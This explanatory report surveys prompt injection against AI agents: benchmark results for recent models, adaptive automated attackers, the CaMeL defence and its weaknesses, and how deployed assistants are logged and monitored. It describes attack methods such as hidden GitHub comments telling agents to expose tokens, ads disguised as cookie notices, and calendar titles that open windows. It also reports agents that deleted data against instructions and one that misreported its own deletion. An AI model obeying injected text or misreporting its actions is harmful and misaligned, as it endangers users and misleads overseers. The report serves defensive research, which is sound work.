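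The success rate per attempt can hide how widely an attacker's successes are spread across scenarios. A scenario is one combination of a task, a place for the hostile text and an attacker's goal, and it counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. When Opus 5 operated a desktop, the attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. In the coding tests, the success rate per attempt was almost the same, at 0.56%, but the attacker broke 13 of 40 scenarios.

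### Attackers that learn from failure

The simplest test uses a fixed set of attacks, often texts that worked on earlier models. It is easy to repeat and gives every model the same challenge, but a model can learn to resist those texts and remain vulnerable to new ones. This happened with Gemini 2.5, which remained vulnerable to attacks adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero. Anthropic cites that paper when it warns that fixed datasets can create a false sense of security.

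An adaptive attacker revises its text after each failure. For Atlas, OpenAI trained a language model to do this by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success. The attacker model writes a hostile text and sends it to a simulator, which runs a copy of the browser agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then uses the record to revise the text. It can repeat this process several times before choosing a final attack. OpenAI reports that the resulting attacks could lead the agent through tens or hundreds of harmful steps, and that some used strategies its human testers had not found. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on the successful attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

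This attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. Its successor, GPT-Red, trains against a group of defending models that improve as it does. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the new attacker with human testers in a copy of a public competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. The humans' failure to break a scenario was therefore poor evidence that it was safe.

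An early version of GPT-Red also discovered direct injections that imitate a model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that models mistook this kind of text for their own reasoning. The technique succeeded up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's attacks. The improvement is real, but testing with GPT-Red partly measures how well the model learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. A human attacker who works differently could still find new attacks that succeed.

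Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. For the desktop tests, Shade was optimised directly against the test cases. For the coding tests, it learned on earlier models and then tried the same scenarios on the new ones, so the result could understate the success of an attacker who had practised on Opus 5 itself.

### Results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra

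The table gives results from Anthropic's July card and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. The Claude figures are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting. The last two rows come from a benchmark that mixes coding, desktop and other tool-using tasks. Anthropic ran it on Opus 5, while Gray Swan evaluated Astra.

| Agent | Attacks | Attempts | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
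|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | Shade | 200 on each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts; 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 4 scenarios |
| Opus 5, desktop | Shade | 200 on each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts; 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts; 1 scenario |
| Opus 5, browser | Professional testers' attacks, in Anthropic's own test | 10 on each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts; 11 scenarios | None |
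| Opus 5, mixed tasks | 1,130 from Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 | 2.0% within 15 attempts | – |
| Astra, mixed tasks | 1,810 from Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 | – | 8.5% within 15 attempts |

The added safeguards in the coding and desktop tests are probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that resembles an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The browser tests used auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. No attack did so in the 129 browser scenarios, but that doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks users face, a true rate of 2.3% per scenario would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

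The evidence for the probes was weaker on the desktop. With extended thinking, the probes cut successful attempts from about 15 to 7. Without it, successful attempts rose from 11 to 12, which Anthropic attributes to chance. The scenario count was one in every configuration.

OpenAI also tested Astra with GPT-Red. The model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, which leaves an attack success rate of 0.21% per query. In another test, the agent had a browsing task but could reach only a simulated message board, where planted messages encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs and followed none of the harmful instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol interacted with the board in 84% and followed harmful instructions in 52%.

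Both companies have released newer models since. Claude Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (22 September 2026). But it refused malicious requests in coding and desktop tests less often than any other model Anthropic compared, so resistance to injection and refusal of harmful requests don't necessarily improve together. Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November but still recommends that users start with Opus 5.5 for most work, Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and presents it on its release list as a model for fast computer use. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to the Romanian news site Realitatea.net in *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

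### Reading the trend

Running the same test on successive models gives the clearest evidence of progress. In the July browser test without safeguards, the attack success rate per attempt fell from 31.5% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.70% on Opus 5. On the desktop it fell from 7.14% to 0.54%. In OpenAI's September results, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% on Astra.

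Comparing figures from different system cards is less reliable. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all attacks in a coding environment over 200 attempts, without safeguards. In July, attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts. The model may have become weaker, but the attacks more likely became stronger. Browser figures have the same problem. In an earlier post on browser use, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. In the July test, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 31.5%.

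In desktop tests, VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 attempts when safeguards were on. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If the test was unchanged in July, the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded had fallen from 11 to 1 in about five months.

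A more capable model isn't always harder to manipulate. Without safeguards, the browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time on Claude Mythos 5 but 0.93% on the smaller Sonnet 5. Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 safer in the coding tests but raised its failure rate in the browser tests from 17.8% to 31.5%. An assessor therefore needs the result for the particular model, setting and type of task in use.

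### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so a defence that stops 99% of attempts would more likely than not let at least one attack through if an attacker tried 100 times.

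The published results show that real attempts are not independent. The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports on a Gray Swan benchmark. The results for the other two models come from Anthropic's July card.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
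| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates because it gives every attempt the same chance of success. Suppose an attacker always succeeds on one scenario in a hundred and never on the rest. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, so the formula gives a 63% chance of breaking a scenario within a hundred attempts, but the attacker would break only 1% of the scenarios. The desktop results for Opus 5 are close to this extreme. At a uniform rate of 0.54%, 200 attempts would break a scenario about 66% of the time, or roughly nine scenarios out of 14. The attacker broke only one, succeeding in about 15 of the 200 attempts on it.

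That is reassuring for a user whose tasks resemble the other 13 scenarios, but not for one whose tasks resemble the weak scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded, 14 times the published average. Users can't tell from the overall rate which group they are in.

An attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so a rate measured with unchanging attacks can make the formula's prediction too low. But detection can stop a series of attempts early. Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than reality because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target and risk being noticed if they keep trying. However, an attacker can practise on their own account with the same product before messaging the victim, as Yair did with Gemini.

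When an attacker targets many people, the average probability of success is more useful than the formula. If 10,000 assistants read a hostile web page and obey it with an average probability of 0.2%, the expected number of victims is 10,000 × 0.002 = 20. The expected number is the same even if the attempts aren't independent, but the actual number can then vary much more. Assistants that use the same model tend to share its weaknesses, so one text may fail almost everywhere while another takes over thousands of assistants.

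### Safeguards that remove tools

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, an optional setting for people at higher risk. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* explains that it disables certain tools deterministically, so no text in the model's context can switch them back on. According to Gend's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT in this mode can browse only cached (saved) copies of web pages and can't use Agent Mode or Deep Research.

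Cached pages block the method that the Gemini researchers used to steal calendar titles, because opening a saved copy sends no request to the attacker's server. Hostile text in a cached page can still distort ChatGPT's answer. Lockdown Mode protects people from attacks on a computer-using agent by turning off Agent Mode, so anyone who needs an agent has to accept more risk. OpenAI puts "Elevated Risk" labels on certain features of ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding agent Codex to make that choice more visible.

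OpenAI recommends that people who keep the Atlas agent on use it without logging in to websites where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow tasks. A hostile email can more easily influence an agent told to deal with the inbox however it sees fit than one asked to draft a single reply.

OpenAI also instructs its deployed agents to ask for approval before certain purchases and messages. In September it measured the effect in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. The approval instructions reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. With the instructions, Astra still carried out unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests. Its rate of data leaks was 4.5%, slightly higher than without them. Unlike Lockdown Mode, this safeguard depends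 on the model following text in its context.

### Checks by outsiders

Gray Swan's benchmark is the main link between the companies' claims and outside testing. It draws on a red-teaming competition, in which people try to break a system with its developer's permission. Participants searched for attacks on leading models across 28 scenarios, with goals that included stealing private data, destroying data, taking over systems and making payments. Anthropic then used 1,130 of the attacks that worked well across several models. Gray Swan built the benchmark with several model developers and two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. The involvement of the two government bodies makes the design more credible, but Anthropic ran the test on its own model.

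Companies can also test a live product with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. Anthropic reported results from one in earlier system cards, but in July it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5, so the Opus 5 card has no equivalent result from people attacking the model directly.

Results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show how much a determined human attacker can raise the measured success rate. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each with auto mode on and recorded no successful attacks. It also reports that a later targeted attack by Rehberger succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. The two results are compatible because the first is an average over the attacks the firm tried, while the second is the success rate of one attack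 that Rehberger had already found to work.

Cisco's tests of 15 models were also independent of the developers. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks often succeeded more when testers could continue a conversation instead of sending one prompt. The success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cisco and SC Media call these attacks prompt injections, but the testers sent their requests directly to the models, including some for hate speech, which is closer to jailbreaking. The study supports testing models against persistent attackers, but it doesn't measure how often attacks through hostile emails or web pages succeed.

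### Why the figures do not form a ranking

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results can't be compared directly, so the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra don't show that Claude is four times as safe. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both sets of results, with an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic used attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI used a larger set that also included attacks from April. The newer attacks may explain the difference, but the tests may also have used different versions or settings of the model.

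The tests also differ in which safeguards were on. Anthropic tested Claude without its added safeguards but tested competitors through their public services, which may have had safeguards of their own. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. The choice of attacks can also favour one model over another. Anthropic warns that its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable because the test came from a competition in which participants had attacked that model, so it includes texts already known to work on Gemini.

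In Anthropic's July test, Opus 5 had a large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lack of added safeguards should have worked against Claude. This is reasonable evidence about those two models and those attacks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, accepts the improvement but maintains that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general.

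The companies' internal results are even harder to compare. OpenAI's 0.21% is an average per query against its own attacker, which resembles the one it used in training. Anthropic's 0.54% comes from Shade and is concentrated in one desktop scenario. A buyer could get a fairer comparison by running the same attacks on both finished products, with the safeguards, permissions and tasks the buyer intends to use.

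### From desktops to devices

The test closest to an attack on a physical device targeted a vending machine in OpenAI's office, managed by an AI agent from Andon Labs. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise in. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July. This shows that practice in a simulation can carry over to a working machine, but the harm was commercial, and three successes against one agent are too few to estimate a success rate.

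The main results in both system cards cover coding, browsers, desktops and other software tools. They don't give separate rates for heating, locks or shutters, or for an assistant that reads notifications aloud while the user drives. A low rate on desktop tasks may not carry over to those cases, because an injected request to turn up the heating looks more ordinary than one to send a resignation letter.

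A success rate also counts every successful attack equally. On the Gemini study's scales, switching on a lamp and opening a window differ by two levels of impact, but each would count as one success. An assessor would need separate rates for each device and action, measured with the voice prompts and confirmations that people use. This need is growing because Anthropic now promotes Fable 5.2 for hardware tasks that include controlling robots, as Goel reports.

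## CaMeL: a design that keeps untrusted text from choosing actions

Training has made models less likely to obey hostile text, but they still sometimes do. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a system that doesn't rely on the model to resist such text. CaMeL determines which actions are possible before any model reads untrusted text.

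### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model sees the user's request and can call tools, but never sees the content of emails or web pages. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. It stores its results in variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing their contents.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in Willison's pattern. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address and send the document. But hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the plan exactly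 and sends the document to the attacker.

To prevent this, CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and gives each value tags, which DeepMind calls capabilities, that record its source and who may read it. Through this data provenance tracking, a value calculated from an untrusted value is also treated as untrusted.

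Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a rule about which values the tool may accept. A policy for email might allow trusted recipients and require the user's approval for anyone else. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter would ask the user unless the address was on a trusted list.

### Setting the heating from a calendar

Suppose a user says, "Read my next appointment and set the heating for when I get home." The assistant's trusted settings contain a journey time of 30 minutes and a preferred temperature of 20 degrees. The privileged model, or planner, might write this program:

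```
event = get_next_appointment()
end   = ask_reader("When does this end?", event, answer_type=time)
home  = end + 30 minutes
set_heating(start=home, temperature=20)
say(event.title, home)
```

The interpreter runs it as follows:

1. It fetches the appointment and tags it as untrusted, because anyone who can send an invitation could have written it.
2. It gives the appointment to the quarantined model, or reader, which must answer with a time.
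3. It adds the journey and tags the result as untrusted too.
4. It checks the policy for the heating. Suppose the policy accepts a start time from the calendar only between 4 pm and 11 pm, and a temperature only from the user or the settings. Both values pass, and the interpreter sets the heating.
5. It reads out the title and the time.

Suppose the title contains an instruction to open the window, as in the Gemini attack. Gemini's orchestrator chose its next tool after reading the title, but CaMeL's planner has already finished by then, and its program contains no command for the window. The reader may follow the instruction, but it has no tools, and the interpreter rejects any answer that isn't a time.

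This protection has to last into the next turn. If the planner receives the whole conversation when the user says thanks, its input will include the hostile title, and delayed tool invocation could work again. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) warn about the same problem in agents that keep a history between tasks. To prevent this, earlier answers would have to stay hidden from the planner or reach it only as variables.

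The attacker can still change the heating schedule. If the appointment ends at 5 pm, the heating should start at 5.30. Hostile text in the invitation could make the reader return 9 pm instead, so the heating would start at 9.30 and the user would come home to a cold flat. The policy would allow this because 9.30 is within the permitted hours. A stricter policy could reject any time taken from an invitation, but then the assistant couldn't do what the user asked. The program could instead copy the end time from the calendar's time field without using a model. Hidden instructions then couldn't change the time, but an attacker could still send an invitation to a false appointment.

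The attacker also controls the title that the user hears, and could put a fake message in it like the one in Yair's notification attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) notes that CaMeL doesn't inspect the assistant's answers, and proposes scanning them for suspicious links and instructions.

### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls must stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs and which values the tools receive, but it can't add a step. The interpreter also blocks planned calls that break any policies someone has written. Without policies, an attacker could still replace Bob's address.

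The guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy. The "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier put a company's text in the user's message, so the planner would treat the instruction to remember the company as part of the request. Tallam and Miller suggest screening the initial request as well, but such screening can miss attacks.

The interpreter must also track every dependency, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current one can miss some. Suppose a plan sets the temperature to 20 and raises it to 23 if the reader finds that guests are coming. If it finds that none are coming, the temperature stays at 20 and may keep its trusted tag, although untrusted text helped determine it.

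Private information can also leak indirectly. In an example from Tallam and Miller, a program reads a secret number and requests a web page that many times. Whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the requests, even though the program never sends it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. Each test combines a harmless task, such as forwarding a summary of unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar events to an outside server. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the hostile text appears where a stranger's text naturally would, such as in the body of an email. A program, rather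 than a model, then checks whether the agent took an action such as sending an email or transferring money.

Tallam and Miller cite a 67% task completion rate for CaMeL from DeepMind's 2025 paper. Later tests by developers of competing defences found similar security but much lower completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *Kairos* (2026) reports tests with three models and CaMeL's policies switched on. On average across the four environments, at most 0.4% of attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 26% to 41% of tasks under attack. Progent, another defence, completed 32% to 70%, but 5% to 12% of attacks succeeded against it.

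These tests may understate what CaMeL can do. Competing developers have little reason to tune it, and the SecureClaw comparison used an adapted version. CaMeL's planner also has to write code to handle a tool's result before the tool runs, so it needs a description of the result's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave out the format, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to get reasonable completion rates.

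Their own study compares CaMeL with undefended agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator, an arrangement similar to Gemini's, and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. They set no policies. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
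| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made a large difference for the two models that were easy to attack. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed. Flash Lite's low attack success rate may partly reflect limited ability, since it completed only 28% of the harmless tasks without CaMeL.

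### Instructions between agents

Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in this study exploited the way one agent instructs another. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applications to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the applications, which contained a hostile instruction. The orchestrator's planner never received them, but its program pasted the summary into a request to a notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

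Every agent used CaMeL, but the untrusted text became trusted when it passed between them. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately. The receiving planner gets a request to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient, while the content and the recipient's name stay in variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool.

An assistant like Gemini would need this extension, since its calendar and home agents are separate. The additional loss in task completion seems modest. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 points and a further 0.85 points.

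### Agents that operate a screen

CaMeL is harder to use when an agent works by clicking and typing. Such an agent normally looks at the screen after every action to decide what to do next, but CaMeL's planner can't look at the screen, because a web page or an advertisement could contain hostile text. Policies are also harder to write. A "send email" tool has a clear meaning, but a click could close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under it.

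In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a plan in advance that covers many possible screens. A plan might tell the agent to close a cookie notice if there is one, and otherwise to look for the search box. While the plan runs, the reader examines screenshots and reports what is visible and where the buttons are. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo.

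The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications. They report that it retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence. With CaMeL, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 62 of these tasks (57%). On a single attempt, the agent completed 31 (28%). The single-attempt figure is closer to what a user would experience, because software can't always tell which of five attempts worked. The undefended agent was also limited to 15 steps per task, which lowered its overall score to 37.7%, from a published 58.1% with 50 steps.

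Foerster and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 19% for a small open-source model, but the model had three attempts with CaMeL. When limited to one attempt with CaMeL, it completed 51 of 339 automatically scored tasks, fewer than the 60 it completed without CaMeL.

An attacker can still influence which branch the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan included closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code stopped this for some advertisements but not others. A second model had trouble telling false notices from real ones, and small changes to an image's pixels defeated even the strictest version of that check. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and 6.57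 times as many with the second model.

### Simpler rules and a front door

A developer can also reduce the risk by limiting what one assistant can access. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an assistant has all three, an attacker can use untrusted content to make it steal the data. Willison recommends that people avoid the combination altogether, particularly if they connect tools from different suppliers, because no single supplier can protect them.

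Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

If an assistant reads messages aloud and can unlock the front door, the messages are both private data and untrusted content. If it can't send data out, it avoids the lethal trifecta, but a hostile message could still make it unlock the door. Willison's rule concerns data theft, so it doesn't help determine whether the door is safe.

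Under the Rule of Two, this assistant is dangerous because it reads strangers' messages, has access to a lock and can open it. The developer could restrict it to messages from trusted senders, but one of them might be a former partner or someone whose phone has been stolen. Removing its access to the lock would be safer, but then it couldn't open the door. Requiring the user to approve each unlocking would let the assistant keep doing both, but the lock's own app should word the question so that an attacker can't disguise it, as Yair did with Gemini.

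Another option is to unlock the door in a new session, whose context contains no messages. This works only if the assistant hasn't copied anything from the messages into its saved memory.

The rule is simple to apply because it doesn't depend on how serious an action is. An assistant that reads private messages and switches on a lamp also has all three properties, so it needs the same supervision as one that unlocks a door. Meta says the rule doesn't replace other protections.

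CaMeL can require approval for some requests and not others. If the user asks only to hear the messages, the plan contains no command for the lock, so no approval is necessary. But if the user says, "Unlock the door when the courier messages," the plan has to include that command, and anyone who can pass for the courier can get in. A policy could require that the message come from a known number or that the user approve each unlocking.

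### Costs and use in products

Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues found in harmless tasks happened because the planner had fixed its program before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a message turns out to require one. CaMeL can't fully handle a request such as "Do whatever Anna asks in her email", because the actions depend on text the planner isn't allowed to read.

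Policies can make an assistant fail more tasks. *SPA* (2026) describes a related design that also plans before reading outside data. Without policies on how data could flow, it completed 53% of AgentDojo's tasks, and four attacks succeeded. With them, none of 949 attempted attacks succeeded, but completion fell to 29%. That is a large loss for stopping four attacks, though AgentDojo probably understates the benefit. It pairs each task with an unrelated malicious goal, so most attacks have to add an action, which a fixed plan already blocks. Policies matter more against attacks that change a detail of a planned action, such as its recipient or time.

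Somebody also has to write those policies. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. A household has fewer devices but would probably depend on the manufacturer's defaults, as with sandboxes. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires users to think about policies.

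Asking the user to approve every uncertain action can lead to approval fatigue. Tallam and Miller propose allowing low-risk reading after a basic check, asking for a quick confirmation before changes within the user's own environment, and requiring stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. Under this scheme, changing the heating schedule might need a quick confirmation, while unlocking the door might need stronger approval. They also estimate that having a second model read ten emails could take more than ten seconds, but they used response times for GPT-4, a much older model.

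CaMeL has influenced at least one product, Google's Chrome browser, through the User Alignment Critic. Google Cloud lists this critic among the protections for Chrome's auto browse feature. But Chrome's main planning model still reads web pages, which Parker says makes it inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. Hostile text on a page can make the planner propose an action, and the critic then has to detect that the action doesn't serve the user. Reading pages lets Chrome's agent adapt to what it finds there, but the agent lacks CaMeL's guarantee that hostile text can't add an action to the plan.

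## How assistants in use are monitored

Chrome's agent still reads web pages while it plans, and Gemini's voice assistant reads strangers' messages aloud. Their operators have to expect that some injections will succeed, and they need a way to detect them. Detection is difficult because a successful injection may leave only valid commands from the user's own account, with no malicious program or failed login.

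### What a log has to contain

A smart-home app might record that the user's account opened a window at 8.03. To find out why, an investigator needs to know what was in the assistant's context at that moment. The table lists the records needed for this and what the calendar attack on Gemini would have left in each.

| Record | Entry after the window attack |
|---|---|
| The user's messages | A question about upcoming meetings, then a word of thanks |
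| The source of each piece of context | An invitation title, with its sender and the time the assistant read it |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and the agent that made it | The calendar agent lists events; the home agent opens a window |
| Confirmations, as the user saw or heard them | None |
| Changes to saved memory and scheduled tasks | None |
| The device's own status | Window open |

The log has to keep outside text in its raw form. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a bug report that someone filed in July 2026 with a Google project on GitHub, the code-hosting site. A person reading the page saw an ordinary complaint about a crash. The raw text, which the project's AI agents received, also contained a comment that GitHub never displays, with instructions to expose an access token. A log of the displayed page would not contain the attack.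 For confirmations, the log has to show what reached the user. In Yair's notification attack, the model's output asked about the window, but the user never took in the question.

A transcript of the conversation can also differ from the model's context. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, cite an OpenClaw assistant whose user had told it to suggest deletions but not make them. The assistant lost that instruction when it compacted its context, and deleted more than 200 emails. An investigator with only the transcript would see the instruction but not why the model failed to follow it.

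Finally, the software that carries out the tool calls should write the log, because the agent's own account can be wrong. Wang and colleagues point to Replit's coding agent, which deleted a company's production database in 2025 and then misreported what it had done.

### From an open window back to an invitation

With these records, an investigator can work backwards from the command that opened the window. The user's last message before that command was "thanks". No earlier message mentions the window, the user confirmed nothing, and no saved routine was due. The only text about a window is the title of an invitation from somebody else, which entered the context one turn earlier. Software can search other sessions for device actions that follow the arrival of outside text and have no matching request.

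The order of events doesn't prove that the title caused the command, since models also make mistakes without an attacker. The investigator can test this by replaying the session several times against a simulated window, with and without the title. Wang and colleagues use this method on publicly reported incidents. For an injection, they replace the hostile text with neutral text of the same length in the control version. Across 108 replications, agents built on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause present, and in at most 1% without it. A single replay proves little, because most runs were harmless even with the cause present. Another 23 of the replications caused harm only with older or weaker models, so an operator that has replaced the model since the attack may be unable to reproduce it.

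### Checking what comes in and what goes out

An operator can look for attacks in the text that enters the context or in the actions that follow. Anthropic does both in auto mode, the setting that lets Claude Code run most actions without asking. A probe inspects tool results and, if it flags something, adds a warning to the context before passing the text on. A false alarm therefore causes little disruption, but the agent may still follow malicious instructions despite a warning.

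The classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls judges them against what the user wanted, but it doesn't receive the agent's own explanations. The security blog mbgsec (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that an agent might otherwise lead the classifier to a bad decision by arguing that the user had implicitly approved an action.

Scanning incoming text can expose an attack before it takes effect, but the same words may be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote them. Nakibly and Babo note that a software project may tell its own agent to skip a bug report, but an outsider who writes the same instruction may be attacking the project.

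Checking actions doesn't require recognising the attacker's wording, and it can also catch harmful mistakes that involve no attacker. But it is little use when the attack needs no unusual action, as when Gemini read out a fake message from the victim's manager. A series of actions can also be harmful even if each one looks acceptable by itself, as *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* notes of Rehberger's attack on Claude Code.

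In *Silent Egress* (2026), a test agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs on harmless pages, so any contact was a reliable behavioural sign of an injection. But the researchers knew the server's address, whereas a real monitor would have to pick out an unknown address from all the sites that agents visit for legitimate reasons.

### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are probably rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alerts. Suppose an assistant handles a million sessions, 10 of which contain an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. It would flag about 10 attacks and about 1,000 harmless sessions.

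| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| No attack | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

The operator gets about 1,010 alerts, of which 9 or 10 are genuine, so a given alert has about a 0.9% chance of being genuine (9.5 / 1,009.5). Detecting every attack would add only half a genuine alert on average. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 105,000 harmless sessions.

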